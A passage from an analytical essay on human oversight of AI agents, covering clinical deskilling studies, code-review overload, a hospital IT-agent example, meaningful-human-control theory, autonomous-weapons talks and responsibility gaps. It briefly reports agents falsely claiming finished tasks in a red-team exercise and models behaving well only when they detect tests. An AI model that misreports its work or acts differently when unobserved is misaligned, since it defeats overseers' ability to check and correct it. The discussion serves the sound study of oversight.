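Some direct evidence from colonoscopy now supports Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

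*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to Scientific American, the researchers think that continuous use of such tools can leave doctors less motivated and less focused.

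The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. The Hospitalist also reports that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That could mean the best doctors declined the most, but a larger drop would also be expected if those centres' rates had been high by chance in the three months beforehand.

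A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. This final rate differed little from the first once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each procedure.

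The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A moderate loss of skill would fit both results, but the evidence so far doesn't support much more than that.

Patients may still be better off while the system is running. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. Lost skill matters when the system is unavailable or wrong. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested whether doctors had become worse at noticing the system's mistakes.

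The engineer will need her own skills when the agent breaks down. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. The hospital might have her run part of the network herself for one day a month, a small burden compared with discovering during a failure that she has forgotten how to restore a database.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

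Software companies log their reviews, so their records show what happens to overseers when AI gives them much more to review. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request. Normally a colleague reads it, comments if something looks wrong, and approves it before the change is merged into the program. If AI wrote the change, a person decides during this review whether to accept it.

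*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI within a year. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly output per active developer roughly doubled. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

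| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. It seems that each person could do only a fixed amount of careful reading, and the company had reached that limit.

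The merge rate dipped only slightly, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The merge rate is hardly evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because it would also stay high if reviewers approved whatever they saw. Reversals are better evidence, since careless approval should eventually lead to more of them, but a developer reverses a change only after somebody notices the fault. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

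The records don't show how carefully anyone read. Someone who approves a change without commenting may have studied every line and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also did not approve AI's work automatically. Pull requests written by AI got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

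Evidence is mixed on whether people check AI's code less carefully than other code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments than those from people, although people merged the agents' pull requests faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by a person and AI received no explicit review before developers closed them.

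Weak oversight may be partly due to the volume of work people have to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. This gap disappears when each contributor, rather than each pull request, counts equally, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, from about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before these tools came into use.

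### The engineer's day in numbers

The hospital's engineer has far more to review than any of these programmers. Suppose that 10 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are harmful. If she looks at every action, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, she will catch 8, miss 2 and raise about 200 false alarms. The share of her alarms that are real is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.8}{10 \times 0.8 + 9{,}990 \times 0.02} \approx \frac{8}{208} = \frac{1}{26}$$

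At 30 seconds per action, the review takes 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. Spending another five minutes on each alarm to find out which are real would add 17 hours.

Catching more harmful actions would hardly make her alarms more believable. Even if she caught all ten, only one alarm in 21 would be real. Cutting her false alarms to 0.2% of harmless actions would help much more, making two in seven alarms real. A safer agent would make her alarms less believable. If it took one harmful action a day instead of ten, only one alarm in 251 would be real at her original error rates, and she and her colleagues would have good reason to start ignoring the alarms.

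Reviewing every action would take her 83 hours a day, so she has to leave most of them unreviewed. The table compares full review, a random sample that fills one shift, and a filter that sends her 500 actions a day, such as those that delete data or affect intensive care. Her accuracy is the same in all three cases.

| What she reviews | Hours | Harmful actions caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
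|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions | 83 | 8 | 2 | 200 | 4% |
| A random 960 | 8 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 19 | 4% |
| 500 from a good filter, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones | 4.2 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 42% |
| 500 from a poor filter, including 5 of the 10 | 4.2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 29% |

Random sampling is almost useless for stopping harm, but it is a good way to measure how often the agent causes it. In thirty days she would look at 28,800 actions and find about 23 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the rate and notice if it doubles.

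With the good filter, the reviewer catches nearly as many harmful actions as she would by reviewing everything, in a twentieth of the time. If she used the rest of her shift to spend almost a minute on each of the 500 actions, and this raised her catch rate to 90%, she would catch 8.1 harmful actions a day, slightly more than by rushing through all 10,000.

The hospital can't tell from her alarms alone whether its filter is good or poor, because she never sees the harmful actions that the filter leaves out. She could spend the rest of her shift checking a random sample of the actions it leaves out. If she checked 460 a day, she would find about six harmful actions in a month if the filter was poor, and about one if it was good. This is a rough check, but she has no other way to learn that the filter is failing before something goes wrong.

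The 80% is the least certain number here, since it assumes that she is as alert for the last action as for the first. The hospital could measure it by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands and counting how many she catches. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### What an overseer needs

Catching a harmful action helps only if the engineer can then do something about it. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, which would look roughly like this in the hospital.

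1. *Causal power.* She can make a real difference to what the agent does or to its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
2. *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about the agent, the risk and the likely results of stepping in, though she does not need to know everything.
3. *Self-control.* She can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
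4. *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risks. If her bonus depends on how rarely she interrupts the agent, she may not want to enough.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. They also hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible.

Organisations often provide only the most visible part of the first condition. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an available takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. Measures that serve one condition can also damage another. The engineer may pay closer attention if she has to explain her decisions, but she may let doubtful actions pass if she has to file a report each time she overrules the agent.

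A lack of real choice also affects how overseers see themselves. In a drone oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and less causally connected to a crash. This doesn't show how well they performed, and other people might still blame them. But someone who thinks her decisions make no difference has little reason to make them carefully. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends that designers make oversight stimulating and give overseers some autonomy and a visible purpose.

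Gaube and colleagues turn the four conditions into practical questions, in a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They treat monitoring as signal detection, the search for signs of trouble among many ordinary events. Someone who raises the alarm on weaker evidence will catch more harm but also raise more false alarms. To catch more harm with fewer false alarms, the hospital has to improve the evidence or that person's ability to use it.

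To oversee an AI system well, a person needs to have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. If a log reaches an engineer an hour late, she doesn't have the information when she needs it, and a warning buried among 300 others is hard to notice. She also needs the authority and skill to step in, and a way to do so in time and without unacceptable downsides.

The framework also divides oversight among several people. The engineer may stop a single command, while a developer looks for patterns over weeks and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can insist on changes when the hospital is breaking rules or contracts. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for planning this oversight on cases from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to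 the other. The trials did not measure whether the template prevents harm.

### Where oversight works

People catch some of machines' errors, and some arrangements make this more likely. Sterz and colleagues describe one in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it without asking anyone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely. The hospital's agent could work like this when it diagnoses a fault, and ask the engineer only when it can't narrow the possibilities to a single cause.

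Overseers can also judge a case themselves before they see the AI's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. Practising on deliberately inserted errors during training can help them recognise real ones later. Dividing the work may also help. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in other ways that could explain this.

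The people who classified birds in the earlier experiment succeeded because they were better than the machine at the task and could tell when to overrule it. The engineer sometimes has a similar advantage. She may know that a ward is moving to another floor on Thursday, or that its night staff still use an old printer that isn't on any network map. The hospital should send her the commands that depend on this kind of knowledge. The experiments suggest that if it also gives her the final say over the order in which the agent installs routine updates, she will more often make the result worse.

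## What makes human control meaningful?

Giving the engineer the final say gives her some kind of control, but it may not be the kind that makes it fair to hold her responsible when the agent injures a patient. Control that does make this fair is called "meaningful human control." Philosophers have worked out a fairly exact account of what it requires, borrowing much of it from the theory of free will. The phrase itself comes from a dispute about weapons.

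### The dispute about weapons

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, called on governments to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It was concerned about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement after launch. Some opponents of these weapons thought that no robot could tell a civilian from a fighter reliably enough to obey the laws of war. Some thought it wrong to let a machine decide whether a person dies, however good the machine. Others feared that courts could not hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing. All of them could support the new phrase, which probably helped it spread.

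Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define "meaningful" human control of weapons in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security. They pointed out that someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is not in meaningful control. They asked that people make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also asked that the weapon be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that people can control it effectively. These requirements are sensible, but they don't specify how much information is enough or what the testing would have to show.

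Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a convention on conventional weapons. 128 countries have ratified the convention, and any one of them can block a decision. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by their expert group, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures such as limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

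The expert group agreed on a non-binding final report on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. A working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) confirms that the August draft contained all four requirements. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey says it understands that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require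 constant direct control.

A review conference in November then gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an international instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they may recommend whether it should be binding, and that 163 states had called for negotiations a month before the conference. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference did not commit to binding rules, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty that year. So the states in these talks agree that people must keep control of such weapons, but not on how to show that they have it.

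### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents the best-known theory of such control, which starts with people rather than machines. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can be responsible for actions that have causes in their genes, brains and upbringing. Compatibilists think they can, as long as they have the right kind of control. This view suits a theory of human control over machines because it doesn't tie responsibility to an uncaused power that only humans have. If responsibility did require such a power, handing any decision to a machine might immediately end that responsibility.

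Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their account of the right kind of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who called it guidance control in 1998. Guidance control requires the "mechanism", the process that leads a person to act, to meet two conditions.

1. *The mechanism responds to reasons.* Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise that reason and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with a severe fear of open places may see a person in the street whom he could rescue at no serious risk, accept that he ought to go, and still be unable to leave the house. His mechanism does not respond to reasons well enough for him to be responsible.
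2. *The mechanism is the person's own.* She sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to her for those effects, and she bases both beliefs on evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her mechanism and cannot blame it afterwards. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the mechanism isn't hers.

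The first condition refers to circumstances that may never arise, but only to describe the actual mechanism. Similarly, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and we describe its fragility by saying what would happen if somebody did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon acts partly through its software, so it matters whether she and the weapon together respond to reasons.

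### Tracking

To make "responds to reasons" more precise, they use an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan is watching Federer beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While she is away making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to the previous year's final, also between Federer and Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and turns off the television, sure that he has won. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief was true and she had good grounds for it, but she didn't know he had won.

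Let $P$ be "Federer wins" and $B$ "she believes that Federer wins". Besides requiring that $P$ and $B$ are both true, Nozick requires two conditionals:

$$\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B \qquad\qquad P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B$$

The arrow with a box means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The first conditional fails here, because if Federer had lost, she would have seen the same old footage and believed that he had won. Read as the ordinary "if … then" of logic, it would count as true, because its first part, "Federer does not win", is false. Nozick says that a belief tracks the truth when both conditionals hold.

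A system under meaningful human control has to track both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. It would report children at a target if and only if children were there. Its behaviour would also have to change if those people's reasons changed, for example because the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives. A system that works with probabilities can qualify if it is reliable enough for its purpose, though somebody has to decide how reliable is enough. This tracking condition requires the system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" in this way, however many layers of software separate a person from the result.

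Good results don't guarantee tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. If a test set has equal numbers of each animal, with 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies standing in snow, a program that answers "wolf" whenever there is snow and "husky" otherwise will score 95%. The same program will misclassify every husky in a snowy field.

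Engineers can improve tracking by making a system respond to more of the things that matter, or by changing its surroundings so that fewer of those things come up. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under meaningful control on roads where cyclists have a separate lane.

### Tracing

The tracing condition comes from ownership, the second half of guidance control. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car at the moment of a crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

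When machines are involved, responsibility can be traced through many people. Airliners have systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven had argued earlier that a pilot must check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check for him. If this check is neglected and the system later prevents him from avoiding a crash, responsibility traces back to the missing check. But a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

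The condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its effects may be. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

At least one person must meet both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody intends any misuse, yet there is a responsibility gap.

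A system can meet both conditions and still serve bad ends. A commander may use a weapon for an unlawful attack because it gives her an advantage, knowing that the weapon cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to her reasons and she understands it, so it is under meaningful human control, and she is guilty. A theory of responsibility should imply this, because if only decent uses counted as controlled, the worst users could claim that they were not in control.

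### The two conditions in the hospital

Suppose that the hospital's agent has never restarted a server during the evening drug round. It may be avoiding the round itself, or it may have learned to leave busy servers alone, and the servers happen to be busiest during the round. Both rules have produced the same behaviour so far, just as looking for wolves and looking for snow did. The engineer could test which rule the agent follows by moving the round, in a copy of the network, to an hour when the servers are nearly idle.

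That would test whether the agent tracks a fact. To test whether it tracks a reason, she could tell it that for one week an urgent security repair matters more than uninterrupted access to some administrative records. The agent should change the order of its work, then restore the old order when the week ends. If it ignores the instruction, or keeps following it for months, its behaviour doesn't depend on the hospital's reasons in the way the condition requires.

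Tracing can fail in the hospital in the same way as with the weapon. The developer's staff may know that the agent misjudges rarely used servers, and assume that customers will keep it away from them. The engineer knows that she is responsible but has never heard of the weakness. Together they have everything that tracing requires, but no single person has all of it. The developer can easily fix this by telling her about the weakness, but the problem would be much harder to fix if the developer didn't know either.

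### Near and distant reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later added that some reasons are much closer to an action than others. A pedestrian stepping into the road is a near reason to brake, and the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly is a distant one. Baum and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can respond faultlessly to every near reason and still fail to follow the driver's plan. Similarly, the hospital's agent could have a good reason for each repair it makes and still, over a year, always leave the geriatric ward until last because the staff there report fewer faults.

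Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the theory into four properties for designers to aim for. First, the system has an explicit range of morally significant situations in which it may operate. Second, people and the system have adequate representations of each other and of the task. Third, a person's responsibility is proportionate to their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the system's actions are explicitly linked to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The third property would be missing if the hospital could dismiss the engineer over servers she had no authority to touch.

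Evidence from drivers suggests that a person can meet the tracing condition at first and later stop meeting it in practice. In 2023 Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance systems and found that drivers became complacent with experience. Some let their minds wander or fell asleep, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to defeat the check that their hands were on it. The interviews can't show how common such behaviour is, but the drivers' duty to supervise the car was not enough to make them do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had asked for this kind of evidence because they thought an arrangement is reasonable only if people are able and motivated to play their part in it.

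### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues propose written limits for AI agents, in a document they call a normative agenda, to capture the distant reasons. A manager who delegates to a person can leave much of this unwritten, because a new employee picks up the workplace's commitments and the manager can ask whether she sees why something matters. An AI agent has not picked up commitments this way, and a conversation is not guaranteed to change how it behaves.

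An agenda has four kinds of content. The hospital's might include the following.

| Kind of content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep the wards' systems running and secure, and put running first when the two conflict |
| Authorisation boundaries | Never touch the intensive-care servers or delete the newest backup |
| Considerations | Access to drug charts matters more than speed, and no ward should always come last |
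| Escalation triggers | Ask a person before doing anything that affects several wards, or when records disagree about what a server is for |

The considerations apply to cases that the boundaries don't settle, and they don't work like rules. Baum and colleagues take as a working assumption the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a fact can favour an action in one case and count against it in another. For example, an empty ward is normally a good reason to restart its server now. But if the ward is empty because casualties from a road accident are about to arrive, the same fact is a reason to wait.

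The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. For this, Baum and colleagues rely on training that makes the agent responsive to the agenda, restrictions built into its software, and outside restrictions such as network permissions. They distinguish four ways this arrangement can fail, and somebody is accountable for each.

| Failure | What it might look like in the hospital | Who has to answer |
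|---|---|---|
| Specification | The engineer forgets to say that no ward should always come last | The engineer |
| Translation | The developer's software turns "avoid disturbing patients" into "do nothing at night" | The developer |
| Compliance | The software holds the agenda correctly, but the agent acts against it | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the logs with the agenda, or the logs are unreadable | The engineer if she didn't look, the developer if she couldn't |

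Compliance failures already happen. Baum and colleagues cite an exercise in which Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed they had not. A hospital that inspected only its agent's reports would miss these false reports.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the agenda may also become a formality. A hospital could keep a polished document and hold regular inspections without changing anything the agent does. A fairly simple check is to alter one consideration without warning and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. A more difficult problem is that their account of responsibility was developed for one person in charge of one or more agents, and leaves aside cases in which several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. Both are true of a hospital group,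 so the last column of the table would need more work there.

### Whose reasons?

The tracking condition requires a system to follow relevant human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left this open. They want a self-driving car to follow a public authority's traffic rules, and possibly not its owner's private interpretation of them.

Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that this leaves the theory with a problem. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which actually count for or against an action. He thinks a system has to track normative reasons. That seems right, since tracking the engineer's wish to go home early would hardly put an agent under better control. But a normative reason may belong to nobody in particular. If a patient will suffer without her medicine, anyone has a reason to keep the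 drug charts available. Knowing that the agent tracks this reason doesn't tell us whether the engineer, the developer or the hospital's director is responsible.

Baum and colleagues answer that a person's role can give her reasons that other people lack. A professor, for example, has special reasons to make time for her students because she is their supervisor. Similarly, the engineer has a special reason to protect the charts because looking after the servers is her job. The agenda contains the reasons its author has because of her roles, so an agent that tracks the agenda is tracking her reasons. They accept that this restricts the theory to systems for which somebody holds such a role.

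This identifies a responsible person, but I would say tracking does very little of the work.

The agent would behave the same way whether it protected the charts for her reasons or for everybody's, so no test of its behaviour could tell the two apart. She differs from everybody else because the hospital gave her the job and she knows what it involves, which is closer to tracing.

Veluwenkamp's reading also fits badly with the commander who orders an unlawful attack. Her weapon tracks her own reasons for attacking, not the reasons that actually count in favour of it. On his reading, the weapon would therefore not be under meaningful control, although she is clearly responsible for what it does. It may be better to ask separately whether a system follows the person directing it, which bears on that person's responsibility, and whether it tracks the reasons that actually count, which bears on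 whether anyone should use it.

### Control in advance

People also disagree about whether somebody has to be present when the system acts. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro think meaningful control over a weapon requires a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda thinks a commander can have enough control beforehand if she follows a proper procedure for choosing targets and weapons, such as NATO's. What the weapon does then follows from her reasons, as long as she sends it only where it will behave as she intends, and she is clearly at fault if she sends it anywhere else.

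Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because a person can control something without being near it in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow every step without understanding the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess first, including whether the weapon can operate lawfully in the place where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

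Control exercised in advance works only while circumstances stay as the person expected, or if the system detects when they change. A soldier who lays a landmine may know exactly how it works and accept full responsibility for it, but it will explode under a child ten years later just as it would have under an enemy soldier the next day.

The limits on duration and area in the GGE on LAWS draft deal with the first of these, because they reduce the time and territory for which a commander has to make predictions. Escalation triggers deal with the second, but only if the agent recognises that a case is unusual. The hospital can reasonably let its agent install updates on spare servers overnight with nobody on call, since little will change before morning and someone can then undo the work. It has much less reason to do so on a night when a ward is moving to another floor.

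### If nobody can fully evaluate the system

The tracking condition is hardest to meet because of the words "demonstrably and verifiably". Tracking concerns what a system would do in circumstances that may not have arisen. One success can prove that a system has a capability, but even a thousand don't prove that it tracks a reason, because it may have been responding to something else that was present each time. A failure that testers can repeat shows that the system doesn't track the reason in that kind of case.

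Testers can look for such failures by changing one fact at a time. If twenty yes-or-no facts bear on whether to restart a server, that takes twenty comparisons. But if the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another, they also have to change facts together. There are 190 pairs among twenty facts, and

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

combinations of all twenty. At one minute each, running them all would take two years on one copy of the network, or about a week on a hundred copies. That is feasible. The trouble is that each further fact doubles the work, and nobody has a complete list of the facts that matter in a hospital.

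Models that detect tests make this worse. An agent that behaves well because it detects signs of a test may behave differently when those signs are absent. Testers can make the signs harder to detect, but they can't be sure they have removed them all.

Partial evaluation also weakens tracing. The tracing condition accepts someone who is merely in a position to understand the system, such as an engineer who hasn't yet read the manual. But if nobody could write an adequate manual for her agent, she doesn't meet the condition, even if she is appointed to be responsible for it.

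The demand for a demonstration that a system tracks the right reasons seems worth keeping, though as a matter of degree, since no pilot understands every part of an aircraft. A system could instead be called controlled if it does in fact track those reasons, whether or not anyone can show it. But without a demonstration, the engineer couldn't know whether she was in control, and it would be odd to ask her to accept responsibility on those terms. People do treat each other a bit like this, since they trust new colleagues without formally testing their conscience. But they have other evidence about a colleague, including her training and conversation, which Baum and colleagues think are not reliable guides to an AI agent.

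Even with that demand in place, people can still have meaningful control over parts of what an agent does. Following the advice about separate lanes for cyclists, the hospital can narrow the agent's work until the relevant reasons are few enough to test. By moving the drug round to different times, the engineer can show that the agent avoids it at any hour. She can also understand the permissions that keep the agent out of intensive care without understanding the agent itself, provided the agent can't get around them. For work inside those limits, she may well meet both conditions.

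She doesn't meet them for the agent's five-year plan to redesign the network, because nobody has shown which reasons the plan responds to. Baum and colleagues argue that if the people in charge of a high-risk agent cannot express an agenda as reasons, inspect the agent's conduct against it and revise it in good time, they should postpone the deployment rather than relax the standard. On that view, the hospital could put the engineer in charge of routine restarts now but should leave the redesign out of her job description until someone can judge it.

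## Who answers for harm that nobody could foresee or check?

Suppose the hospital puts the engineer in charge of only the agent's routine restarts. Early one morning, the agent restarts two servers that it has permission to restart. In hundreds of tests, it waited for the first to come back before restarting the second. This time it doesn't wait, and a ward that keeps no printed copies loses its drug charts for nine minutes. A nurse who can't see that a patient is allergic to penicillin gives him some, and he nearly dies. Neither the engineer nor the developer can explain why the agent didn't wait.

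The patient may want an explanation, compensation or somebody to blame. He may have to get these from different people. Much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps comes from treating all three as one thing.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for machines that learn. With one assumption made explicit, his argument runs as follows.

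1. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if she can control it and foresee how it will behave.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine can do this, because the machine changes its own rules as it runs.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

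One of his examples was a lift system that learns to keep waiting times short. Its manufacturer can't predict which car will go to which floor, but it can predict that people won't wait long and, if the learning software doesn't control the brakes, that no car will fall. So "foresee" can mean predicting a particular action or knowing what kinds of thing may happen. Anybody could have foreseen that a ward might lose its charts, even though nobody foresaw the pair of restarts on Thursday. The second premise is much more plausible about particular actions than about kinds of harm.

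Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and that neither the programmer nor the commander nor the weapon would qualify. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons. The premise he added about just war concerns deliberate killing, so it does not transfer easily to hospitals, which already use drugs that occasionally harm patients without anyone being at fault.

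Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | What it might look like in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The engineer can't tell the patient why the agent didn't wait |
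| Public accountability | Public bodies that can justify their decisions to a public forum | An official inquiry gets no answers because the software is a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | The developer's managers think patient safety is the customer's business |

These gaps have different causes, and some are much easier to close than others. A hospital could deal with trade secrecy by insisting on access in its contract, but a contract can't make a neural network's reasons clear to a doctor who has to explain its diagnosis to a patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that gaps can arise without machine learning, because large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that no one is clearly at fault.

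Harm involving many people does not always leave a responsibility gap, though. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light for the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. Some accidents with AI may look like responsibility gaps only because nobody has investigated them properly.

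### Would a gap matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. It probably can, but a society could adapt unfairly, for example by always blaming the engineer.

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks that people need not worry much about them. If someone caused the harm through carelessness or malice, that person is to blame as usual, so a gap can arise only where nobody acted carelessly or maliciously.

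Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this position contradicts itself. He thinks that a "responsibility gap" is by definition an absence that people have reason to mind, just as a calamity has to bother somebody to be a calamity. Königs had already answered that if the term works that way, he would say there are no responsibility gaps. That seems a fair answer, since harms for which nobody is to blame would still occur, and a definition can't settle how bad that is.

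Champagne's more substantial worry is about deterrence. Blame and punishment give people a reason to take care, but he argues that they don't work this way on the makers of a truly autonomous robot, because its decisions are causally cut off from theirs. If such a robot murdered people, he thinks it would make no difference whether the Taliban or Disney had built it. This may be true of the robot he imagines, but not of the hospital's agent. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how the developer trained it and what the hospital lets it access, so pressure on either of them can still prevent harm.

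Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and people accept this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it and no one bears an unfair share. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. They object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI.

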